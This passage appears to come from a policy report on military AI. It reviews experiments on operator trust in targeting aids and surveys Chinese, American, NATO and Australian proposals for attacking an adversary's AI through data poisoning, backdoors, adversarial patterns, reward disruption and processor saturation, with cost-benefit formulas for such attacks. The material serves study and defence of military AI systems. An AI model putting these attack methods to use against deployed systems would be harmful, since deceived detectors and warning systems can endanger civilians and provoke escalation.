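In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure mistakes as well as changes of mind, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

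| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row understates the danger because it includes rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12, and members of the public did so almost one time in five. The predictions in the third row adjust for differences in age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background.

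After the researchers controlled for those differences, only membership of the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice, while AI background and trust in AI did not. The cadets' greater knowledge of AI therefore does not seem to explain their better results, which counts against the argument that awareness protects people. Military training might explain them, but so might effort, because the cadets received a little course credit and just under half of those invited took part. Timing may also matter, since the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

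The figure in the last row probably exaggerates how widespread algorithm aversion was, meaning the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Cadets received AI advice in an average of four rounds out of nine, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times in those rounds. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would count as having rejected correct advice.

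Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as sensible calibration, which it is as long as the test record still applies. But even the "extensively tested" AI in the experiment was right only about half the time, because the researchers had randomised its advice. An enemy that deceives a well-tested detector similarly makes its test record a poor guide to its performance, and the people who pay most attention to test results may then be the most vulnerable.

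These participants also worked alone, whereas military decisions usually involve a team. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment with flight crews. Crews that received wrong automated cues were more likely to make the corresponding mistake than crews with a paper checklist, and they talked less before deciding. Automation can therefore reduce discussion, which is one way a team catches errors.

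### Soldiers who distrust the machine

In two experiments, Israeli soldiers were more sceptical of AI than warnings about automation bias would suggest. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the experiments, which involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of a real targeting aid, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, but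 Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in people, and neither summary describes a test using recommendations that an enemy had corrupted. The effect of detail could help an attacker, because if a decoy fools the sensor, the supporting data on the screen will come from the same sensor and make the false target look well founded. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they prompt people to check the output independently.

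An Australian experiment came closer to simulating a deceptive AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Acting as the gunner of a remote weapon, each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were false. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. Neither correct nor false labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions.

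The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. For the sharper version of the first set of clips, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of correct labels includes both a 50 per cent increase and a one-third decrease in the odds of a right decision.

The trainees ignored the labels, which protected them from false ones but also deprived them of help they needed. The person in those clips carried either a rifle or a camera. Read as ordinary log odds, the published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the person had a camera. They often shot people who posed no threat, and a correct label did not noticeably reduce this.

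None of these experiments tested whether people can tell an attack from an ordinary error. They provide some evidence about how people treat doubtful advice, but very little about whether an operator would notice a deception campaign.

### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys of more senior officers measure attitudes rather than decisions. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He showed them descriptions of invented AI systems and randomly varied the systems' features to estimate how much each one affected trust. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, he describes a similar survey experiment in which he varied nine features.

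Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, which Lushenko takes as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. He cites a separate study in which senior British officers considered largely the same factors.

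The survey is better evidence of what would persuade officers to adopt a system than of how they would use one. Officers who answer carefully about an imaginary system may still accept a bad recommendation from a real one when they are tired. The survey also emphasizes human control, which may reassure officers even if the person in control has no way to spot an error.

### Patriot and Vincennes

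In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two incidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that identifies friendly aircraft. The accidents began with an error in an automated decision aid, and the units' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made the problem worse.

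As with the false report about the Chinese ship, the way people handled the Patriots' error matters even though no enemy deception caused it and the software predated deep learning. Telling a crew that errors are possible changes little if the procedure gives them no time or independent information to question one. The commanders who wrote the procedure are then partly responsible. Kahn and colleagues similarly say that orders to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants would be a failure of the organisation, not automation bias in the operator.

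Overruling the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have prevented this shootdown.

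### Deception drills, overrides and fallbacks

Chinese military writers, who also plan to attack enemy AI, have advised their own commanders on this problem. Defense One reports that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, warned commanders that they could come to depend on technology and amplify biases in the training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and running war games in which people practise spotting and overriding bad advice. Later commentary proposed games in which instructors can see when officers override a wrong algorithm and ask the officers to explain why.

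Asking for the reason is useful because an officer can override bad advice by luck. The drills also need plenty of good advice, or officers will learn to reject everything. If the machine is wrong in five of an exercise's 20 yes-or-no decisions, an officer who always overrides it gets five right, while one who always accepts its advice gets 15. Instructors therefore have to count both the good advice officers reject and the bad advice they accept. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of error may need different remedies, since the cadets were better than the public at avoiding only one of them.

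Defense One recommends that American forces give the units that play the enemy their own AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits, and include real and fake targets in every major exercise. This would give operators practice at noticing deception. Published accounts of the Chinese and American proposals include no before-and-after results, so it is unclear how much such drills help or for how long.

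Incident reporting helps because a single unit sees too few errors to recognise a pattern. In the earlier example of a detector whose miss rate rises from 40 to 50 per cent, the defender needed about 100 launchers before the difference stood out from chance. Five brigades facing 20 launchers each could reach that number by pooling their reports. The reports should include the image, the model version and, if known, the correct answer. They also have to reach people who understand both AI and security, and The Cipher Brief's contributor says that organisations often keep AI and security specialists apart.

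A fallback procedure sets out in advance what a unit will do if it suspects an attack. It might require a second sensor to confirm each target, or hand the work back to human analysts until engineers have checked the model. Defense One lists safe fallbacks among the measures American planners need. Human analysts can take over only if they still have the skill. Dobos and colleagues describe a fear among ethicists that soldiers who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them. Analysts could lose the ability to read radar images in the same way, so a unit has to practise working without the software.

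### When distrust is the attacker's aim

Warnings about adversarial attacks can help the enemy if they make operators give up a system that is still useful. The Australian result is consistent with this. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their warning may have led some trainees to disregard the labels, although the trainees may have just preferred to rely on what they could see themselves. Everyone in the experiment received the warning, so the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

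Other research suggests how an attacker could exploit distrust. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people trust an algorithm less after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Lushenko warns that sceptical soldiers may intervene in an AI's decisions so often that they lose its benefits. An enemy could therefore gain by conspicuously fooling an AI a few times, even if the deceptions hid almost nothing.

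A brigade that finds 30 launchers a month with its detector and 10 without it would still find 27 if the enemy's patterns hid three of them. If the brigade then lost trust in the detector and switched it off, it would find only 10 and miss another 17.

An enemy with this aim wants the brigade to discover the attack, whereas one that wants to hide launchers tries to keep its method secret. The first may not even need a method that works in the field, since a well-timed video of a supposedly fooled drone might be enough.

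An enemy can also exploit operators' overconfidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An enemy that saves its attack for the right moment may therefore find that operators have stopped checking the detector, and it benefits again if they stop using the detector after the attack.

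The remedy that researchers usually propose is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as far as its actual performance justifies. Lushenko defines trust itself in similar terms, as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Suppose an operator and an AI disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and their errors are independent and equally costly. The operator should follow the AI if

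a(1 − q) + bq > h

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy without an attack, *b* its accuracy under attack, *q* the chance that an attack is affecting this image, and *h* the operator's own accuracy.

Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time normally and 20 per cent of the time under attack. An operator who is right 77 per cent of the time, like the cadets in practice, should follow it unless the chance of an attack exceeds about 19 per cent. For someone who is right 52 per cent of the time, like the young members of the public, the threshold is about 54 per cent. The same warning should therefore make a skilled operator readier than an unskilled one to overrule the AI.

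Few operators could know all four numbers. Ordinary tests can supply a, red-team tests can estimate b, and practice with feedback shows operators their own accuracy. The value of q has to come from intelligence and incident reports, and it varies by place and from week to week. The errors also differ in severity, since shooting down an airliner does far more harm than sending another drone for an unnecessary second look.

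A useful warning would therefore name the conditions in which the attack works and the outputs it affects. A brigade warned that "the detector is missing launchers with striped roofs, so check those areas by radar" can keep using the detector everywhere else, whereas an operator told only that "the AI may be wrong" has no way to decide when to overrule it. The brigade also needs to know when engineers have fixed the weakness, or its operators may go on ignoring a detector that works again.

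## Military doctrine on attacking an adversary's AI

Counter-AI is military action intended to deceive, degrade or destroy an adversary's AI systems. An army that has studied how its own detectors and assistants fail already has much of the knowledge it needs to attack someone else's. It is hard to tell from public writing whether an army plans to do so, because little of that writing is doctrine in the strict sense of guidance that a command issues and expects its officers to follow. Most of it is signed articles in official newspapers, papers by military academics, and opinion pieces. An article in an official newspaper shows only that the leadership is content for its officers to read the idea, not that the force has adopted it, as a manual would.

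### The Chinese scheme

The most developed scheme for attacking an adversary's AI comes from China. In May 2025, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described counter-AI warfare in a series on future war. According to Defense One, the newspaper divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that the most reliable way to defeat it is to attack all three at once.

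Attacks on data change what the enemy's sensors record or what its models learn. A crew might coat a vehicle and fit it with emitters so that its radar, heat, visual and engine vibration signatures match those of another type of vehicle. This category also includes junk data and corrupted training examples, so it covers both evasion and poisoning.

Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to confuse the model. The scheme also includes breaking a model's "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. A reward is the number that some AI systems learn to maximise by trial and error. Most fielded models have finished learning and no longer receive a reward. Breaking the signal could therefore only work on a system that, unlike an ordinary vehicle detector, keeps learning in the field or plans by scoring its options.

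Attacks on computing power include "hard-kill" strikes on data centres and links, by missile or by hacking, and "soft-kill" saturation, which floods the enemy's processors with electromagnetic noise. Saturation works when signals arrive faster than the computers can handle them:

backlog = (arrival rate − capacity) × time

Suppose a system can process 1,000 signals a second and normally receives 600. If the attacker adds another 600 a second, the backlog grows by 200 a second. After ten minutes it is 120,000 signals, and each new one waits two minutes. A launcher driving at 10 metres a second will have moved 1.2 kilometres by the time the system processes its signal. The defender can avoid the delay by discarding signals that look unimportant, but the attacker can then try to disguise real signals so that the system discards them too.

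The case for hitting everything at once is partly arithmetic. If three independent attacks have a 30, 20 and 40 per cent chance of success, and any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 66 per cent

Different attacks on an AI system can undermine each other. False data misleads a commander only while the system is running and people trust it. A missile that destroys the data centre also ends the deception, and jamming strong enough to overload the processors alerts the operators that something is wrong. An attacker would often do better to deceive the system for as long as that works and then strike the computers.

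A strike on a data centre also exploits no weakness in a learned model, so it is little evidence of how easily a model can be fooled. Such a strike may still be more useful against a force that uses AI than against one that doesn't, because the force may now rely on a few buildings for work that analysts once did in many headquarters.

### How official the Chinese scheme is

Defense One was probably summarizing *Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare*, which Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie published in *PLA Daily* on 20 May 2025. "Intelligentized" is the PLA's term for warfare built around AI. According to Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter on the Chinese armed forces, the article was one of seven on data in war that the newspaper ran that month. They report that Kang and Li expect adversaries such as the United States to depend heavily on AI, and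 call for ways to anticipate and disrupt these adversaries' algorithms and decision cycles.

Related ideas had appeared in the same newspaper five years earlier. An article in PLA Daily (11 February 2020) urged China to build superiority in data, computing power and algorithms. It described future war as having "data in the loop", with the two sides fighting first for control of data. The 2025 scheme targets the same three assets on the enemy's side. Another article in PLA Daily (7 May 2020), on the dangers of military AI, said that breaking into and damaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data.

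Both 2020 articles appeared on page 7, the newspaper's military forum, where one column heading that May translates roughly as "contending views". The 2025 article was also on page 7. This placement suggests that the articles were contributions to a debate more than instructions.

Such articles still deserve attention. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper based on more than 100 Chinese articles, describes *PLA Daily* as a primary means of communicating with the whole force. The newspaper's contributors on AI include people from operational brigades as well as military colleges. But Wang and colleagues also warn that academic writing may not reflect what units do. No Chinese law or white paper defines "intelligentized warfare", according to *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, a Japanese magazine article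 from Toyo Keizai.

The evidence Defense One cites does not fully support its claim that the PLA defines an adversary's AI as a target set and assigns work to hit each part. The training it cites, such as the exercise at Zhurihe, relied on decoys and imitated signatures, which armies would also use against human observers. Its evidence for attacks on the models themselves is a 2024 study in which PLA researchers list techniques such as data pollution, backdoors and adversarial inputs. The study shows that Chinese researchers know these methods, but not that any unit is ready to use them.

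The South China Morning Post's *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields of the future* (2025) quotes Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, as saying the PLA has been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". He cites the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan as wake-up calls. The plan would fill the waters around Taiwan with drones, which gives China a concrete reason to care about anti-AI tactics, since so many drones under heavy jamming would need software to find their own targets.

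### American, NATO and Australian writing

Public American documents mostly treat counter-AI as something an enemy does. The Pentagon's manual on operational and live-fire testing uses the term for techniques that testers must use against American systems. Defense One's list of what the United States already has to counter China includes only measures that protect American models: DARPA's and IARPA's research programmes, NIST's risk framework and the Pentagon's test guidance. The Air Force has come closest to treating AI as a subject for doctrine, with *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), but a doctrine note ranks below a full doctrine publication.

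American deception doctrine is older and was written with people in mind. It has long defined military deception as misleading an adversary's decision-makers so that they act, or fail to act, in ways that help the deceiver's mission. Since a detector is not a decision-maker, a planner using this definition would have to treat it as one of the channels through which a false story reaches a commander, and would ask what the commander does next. That question is useful in counter-AI planning because a wrong label helps the attacker only if someone acts on it.

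The call to attack an adversary's AI comes from opinion writers. In March 2025 Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argued in C4ISRNET that the United States needs a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China. He proposed polluting the data that language models learn from, looking for software flaws that reflect the habits of the organisation that built it, exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders, and burning out computer chips with microwaves.

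The microwave proposal is the most concrete, and de Caro puts the range of existing weapons at about three miles. His idea of polluting data by giving weapons ambiguous names, so that searches return useless results, is weaker. In one of his own examples, searching for "Tonopah" and "Goatsucker" together brings up the F-117 stealth aircraft, so the odd nickname didn't hide it. A language model that reads the surrounding text should also be harder to confuse than a keyword search.

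The United States may have means of attacking AI even though it has no public doctrine for doing so. A government would keep such means classified, because they lose much of their value once the enemy knows about them. The scheme China published in *PLA Daily* is too general to reveal much.

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is a study for NATO, not alliance doctrine. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worked on it with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, using interviews, a workshop and scenarios to explore how adversaries might counter the alliance's AI. The study divides AI into data, algorithms and computing power, as the Chinese scheme does, and considers cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks on each.

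According to the study, military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but the consequences differ once operations depend on it. This is right about stolen weights and altered databases, but it fits evasion poorly, because an adversary can paint a launcher to mislead the AI without access to a network.

The fullest Australian argument for attacking an adversary's AI is an essay in The Forge, a website of the Australian defence department. The essay contrasts a defensive school, which it attributes to Britain and the United States, with an offensive one, which it attributes to China and Russia, and recommends a mixture that it associates with Israel and Singapore. It argues that Australia cannot win a race to build the best AI and should specialise in breaking AI built by others. The essay greatly overstates the gap between American and Australian spending by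 claiming that the United States spent and allocated about $875 billion on AI in 2022. Its own table puts the entire American defence budget for that year at $767 billion and military research on AI at $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion a year. The gap is still large, since Australia's main fund for all new defence technology was worth only $0.5 billion over a decade.

The essay proposes two methods that Australia could use at once. A "data desert" would deprive the enemy's AI of usable data through jamming, false signals, radio silence and removing military information from the internet. "Inverse Logic" would flood the AI with things it has never seen, such as drones that fly like a flock of birds. Most of the data desert measures would also hamper human analysts, so the method adds little that is specific to AI, and a sudden silence in one area may show the enemy where to look. Inverse Logic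 is plausible because it exploits the same weakness that the Marines under the cardboard box did, which is that the model has learned only ordinary behaviour. The essay reports no trial of either method.

Russia is the hardest case to document, because observers can see the tyres on its bombers and the aircraft painted on its tarmac but cannot tell from them whether it is following a doctrine.

### The case for exploiting an enemy's reliance on AI

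The more an army gains from its AI, the more an enemy gains by defeating it. In the earlier example, a brigade finds 30 launchers a month with its detector and 10 without it. An enemy that blinds the detector completely can save up to 20 launchers a month. It can save more if the brigade no longer has analysts who can find launchers unaided.

China's military appears to be increasing its reliance on AI. Wang and colleagues found that *PLA Daily* published one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Writers in the same literature acknowledge weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, including scarce data, inadequate algorithms, backdoors, and commanders who know little about AI. They also worry that "information cocoons" could lead to bad decisions. An army short of its own data may have to train its AI on material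 that others have published, which gives outsiders a chance to tamper with the training data.

Some of the material may be public. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the PLA's interest in systems that process huge volumes of open-source data to support strategic decisions. Anyone can publish on the open web, so an attacker would not need a spy or a captured drone to get material to such a system. Making the system draw a particular false conclusion would be much harder, and misleading a nuclear power about a crisis could also endanger the deceiver.

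Another argument is that ordinary concealment may stop working. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, 張 warns that Chinese decision software can fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture and so find forces Taiwan has tried to hide. 張 recommends polluting the data and using tactical decoys to undermine the software's conclusions. The reasoning is sound if the software does infer the missing parts from surrounding evidence, because an enemy can manipulate that evidence.

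American analysts have reached a similar position. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises a RAND report by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, who expect AI to improve the search for targets by quickly combining data from many sensors. They think that better deception, including campaigns that AI helps to organise, can keep the contest between hiding and finding open, and they want the United States to invest in it. However, combining data from many sensors makes simple concealment harder and also makes fooling any one model less useful.

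Deception can also be very cheap. De Caro's model is chaff, the strips of aluminium foil that British bombers dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The physicist Joan Curran worked out the best size and shape. A strip reflects most strongly when it is half as long as the radar's wavelength:

length = c / (2f)

Here c is the speed of light and f is the radar's frequency. At 560 megahertz, roughly the frequency of Germany's Würzburg sets, the length is about 27 centimetres. The British needed to know only the radar's frequency to make the weapon, which cost little more than the foil.

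Chaff has stayed in use because metal reflects radio waves. Better processing can filter out some of the echoes but cannot prevent them. A pattern computed to fool a particular model depends on that model's weights, which the enemy's engineers can change. The comparison with chaff is therefore a better argument for cheap deception of sensors than for attacks computed against a model.

### The case against depending on it

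An attacker needs a good substitute for the enemy's detector and has to update it as the enemy installs new versions. In RAND's laboratory test, attacks worked almost as well without knowledge of the model, but outdoors even patterns computed with full knowledge of it did not hide a Jeep. The Forge's essay, which favours counter-AI, concedes that a full programme would require the same resources as developing AI, and probably as much time. That undermines its claim that counter-AI is the cheap option for a country that cannot afford the AI race.

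A single software update may also end the effect of an adversarial attack, and the attacker then has to start the intelligence work again. Decoys and nets wear out too, but an army can replace them from the same factory.

Success is also hard to observe. Suppose the enemy normally strikes 10 per cent of the launchers that its drones pass over. If drones pass over 20 launchers that carry the new pattern and none is hit, the pattern may be working, but there is a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that none would have been hit without it. The attacker needs 29 passes without a strike before that chance drops below 5 per cent, and the enemy may have patched the detector by then.

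Uncertainty about whether an adversarial pattern works becomes dangerous when crews rely on it. A crew that trusts the pattern to hide its vehicle from the enemy's AI may stop hanging camouflage nets or start driving in daylight. If the pattern has stopped working, or never worked, the crew is then easier to find than it was before using the pattern.

### The expected gain, compared with a decoy

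These considerations fit into one formula. The expected gain from an attack is

G = p × v × D − I − R

Here p is the chance that the attack works on the real system, v is its value for each day it works, D is the number of days before the enemy finds and repairs the weakness, I is the cost of intelligence and preparation, and R is the loss from revealing the method, mainly the chance to use it later. All the figures below are invented. The 18 days come from the earlier example of a defender's repair cycle. The decoys last longer because no software update can make the system reliably tell a good dummy from a real gun.

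| | Computed pattern | Inflatable decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Value per day while it works | $3m | $0.5m |
| Days before the enemy adapts | 18 | 30 |
| Expected benefit | $16.2m | $12m |
| Intelligence and preparation | $7m | $3m |
| Cost of revealing the method | $5m | none |
| Expected gain | $4.2m | $9m |

The decoys are the better purchase even though the pattern is worth six times as much per day. The pattern would need about a 39 per cent chance of working to be the better choice. It also risks a larger loss, with a 70 per cent chance of losing $12 million and a 30 per cent chance of gaining $42 million, while the worst result for the decoys is a loss of $3 million.

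A force that can afford both the decoys and the pattern can use them together. If the two methods do not overlap, adding the pattern to the decoys brings in another $4.2 million on average, but small changes in the assumptions change that figure a great deal.

| Change | Expected gain from the pattern |
|---|---|
| The enemy repairs its detector in 10 days | −$3m |
| A captured drone raises the chance of success to 0.6 | $20.4m |
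| Crews that trust a failed pattern lose an extra $1m a day for 18 days | −$8.4m |
| The attacker saves it for a two-day offensive worth $40m a day | $12m |

The captured drone makes the largest difference, and it is also the factor an attacker is most likely to misjudge. If tests on a substitute model suggest a chance of 0.6 and the true chance is 0.3, the attacker will expect $20.4 million, choose the pattern, and end up on average $4.8 million worse off than if it had bought the decoys.

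The two-day offensive is the best argument for keeping such an attack in reserve. If the daily value of the decoys rose in the same proportion, they would be worth about $7.7 million over the two days, less than the pattern. An attack that works only until the next patch loses little of its value in a short battle, though decoys are better suited to a long war. The attacker still has to keep the pattern current while waiting, and each new version of the enemy's detector may make the stored attack useless without the attacker knowing.

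### The disclosure dilemma

A force that finds a flaw in an enemy's model may have the same flaw in its own. This is likely when both sides start from the same open-weight model, but it can also happen when they start from different ones, because attacks can transfer between models. Keeping the flaw secret preserves the attack but leaves the force's own systems exposed if the enemy finds the flaw too.

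Chaff presented the same problem. Britain had the foil strips ready in 1942 but did not drop them until July 1943, partly because it feared that Germany would copy them and blind British radar. German engineers had already invented the same device, and their leaders were holding it back for the same reason. By waiting, Britain went without chaff for more than a year and concealed only its willingness to use it.

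The choice can be put as a comparison. If repairing the flaw means giving up the attack, secrecy is worthwhile only when

G > s × q × H

where G is the expected gain from the attack, s the chance that one's own systems share the flaw, q the chance that the enemy finds and uses it, and H the harm that would follow. Take G as $4.2 million, q as 0.3, and H as $54 million, which is 18 days at $3 million a day. If both sides use versions of one open-weight detector and s is 0.8, the right-hand side is about $13 million, and the force should repair its own systems. If its detector is quite different and s is 0.1, the figure is $1.6 million, and secrecy pays.

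Governments face similar decisions about ordinary software, and the United States has a formal procedure for them, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. With learned models, a force can sometimes retrain its own detector against a pattern without telling anyone, protecting itself while keeping the attack available. But an enemy that captures one of its drones may discover the pattern. If the enemy has both the old and new versions of the detector, it can search for the images on which they disagree most, and those images may point to the pattern the new version resists.

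If a force secretly fixes the flaw in its own model, allies who use the same base model are left with detectors that still miss launchers. Warning those allies means more people know about the flaw. Telling the company that makes the model protects every customer who updates, which may include the enemy.

Finding flaws in an AI model helps with both defending and attacking it. Defense One describes Chinese companies that sell protection for AI, including RealAI, whose RealSafe software automatically builds test cases meant to fool a model. A customer can run these tests on its own detector to repair it, or on a copy of someone else's to prepare an attack. The two uses would be hard to separate in export controls or treaties.

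The dilemma is hardest to resolve for weaknesses that nobody knows how to repair, such as the general susceptibility of detectors to new patterns, because disclosing them cannot lead to a patch. The force can still warn its own operators, but thousands of people would read the warning, and the details that make it useful would also reveal to an enemy what the attack looks like.

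## Scenario studies and legal analysis of the consequences

A pattern that fools a detector may redirect a weapon towards a bus, and a government whose AI fails in a crisis may conclude that a war has begun. Researchers cannot reproduce these consequences on a test range, so they invent scenarios and ask experts how governments would react, while lawyers apply existing rules to cases that have not happened yet.

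### RAND Europe's findings

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, examines how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical national infrastructure could affect strategic stability. A companion RAND study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, whether by striking first or by escalating a conflict. Earlier research had focused mostly on how effective AI would benefit its owners and had paid little attention to the effects of disrupting it.

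The team analysed five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences. Because it picked them for variety, they cannot be used to estimate how often each consequence would occur.

RAND Europe found that vulnerabilities in AI, real or perceived, make Britain's defence less credible to allies and adversaries. The damage therefore does not require a working attack. For example, a staged video of a fooled drone could make an ally doubt a promise of protection. RAND (2020) had similarly argued that the perceived potential of AI matters for deterrence whether or not the capability exists.

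The team also found that adversarial attacks may shift the balance towards offence. This is more plausible for language models, which an enemy can test through a commercial service, than for vehicle detectors, because printed patterns have worked poorly against them outdoors. But even a weak attack can be destabilising, and so can a short-lived one, because its owner has a reason to strike before a software update stops it working.

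A further finding is that the spread of the technology strengthens non-state groups and makes it harder to identify who is responsible for an attack. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, similarly argues that breaking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one. That comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because few armed groups could obtain a classified detector or a good substitute for it. These groups can still complicate attribution, because a government only has to believe that one of them might have been responsible.

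The most dangerous scenario involves entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An enemy might feed false signals to the software that sorts the satellites' data to hide a salvo of conventional missiles, and the United States could mistake this for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike. SIPRI would class a nuclear response as inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. It reserves "accidental" for escalation through mistaken or unauthorised acts, and "deliberate" for intended escalation.

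An adversary that deceived an AI system feeding information to nuclear command could create a false impression of an imminent attack, as Saltini points out. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI. But those people still depend on reports from surveillance systems, so keeping AI out of launch decisions would not remove the danger.

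### Attack or malfunction

RAND Europe also found that governments may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction, which could lead to miscalculation and mistrust. The false report about the Chinese ship showed that an ordinary error can spread far without any enemy involvement.

If both causes are rare and produce the same symptoms, the chance that a particular failure was an attack is roughly

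a / (a + m)

Here a is the chance of such an attack on a given day, and m is the chance of a malfunction that looks the same. The table uses invented figures, with the chance of an attack set at one in 10,000 on a peacetime day and one in 200 on a crisis day.

| How often the system fails by itself | Chance that a failure is an attack, peacetime | Chance that a failure is an attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
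| Once in 200 days | 2% | 50% |
| Once in 2,000 days | 17% | 91% |

Leaders would be right to ignore a blank screen in peacetime, but in a crisis the same screen is as likely to mean an attack as a malfunction, so a government that retaliated on this evidence alone would be wrong half the time. A more reliable system makes attacks easier to recognise, but it also makes a malfunction more dangerous, because leaders who are 91 per cent sure of an attack will still be wrong one time in 11.

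A defender can measure m by recording its own failures. RAND Europe's recommendations would help, since they include reviews after serious incidents and sharing information with allies about incidents and attribution problems. The value of a is much harder to estimate, and frightened leaders will probably set it too high.

Time pressure makes attribution harder. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players, including former federal officials, responded to a Chinese influence campaign that led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond usefully. The games concerned domestic unrest, not deceived military systems, but a military staff would face the same difficulty with less time.

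### The Atlantic Council's workshop and scenarios

In its March 2026 study for NATO, the Atlantic Council formed assumptions from public documents and interviews, had experts challenge them at a closed workshop in Washington, and then wrote scenarios for the next decade.

The experts thought adversaries were most likely to take four actions against military AI: blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms, spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the software can recognize, cutting undersea cables, and spying in suppliers' laboratories. Only the misinformation clearly exploits a learned model. Blinded sensors and cut cables would hamper human analysts too, so the experts seem to expect enemies to rely largely on ordinary means. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power the least vulnerable. People fall for phishing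 and personal manipulation, and they lose skills when they delegate work to software.

The workshop used a hypothetical large attack by AI-enabled drones on the Baltic region to study escalation. Participants compared seven responses, from diplomacy to a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and weapons such as lasers and microwaves. They saw sanctions as a medium-term tool. They considered the nuclear option the least likely and most escalatory, and agreed that its use over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

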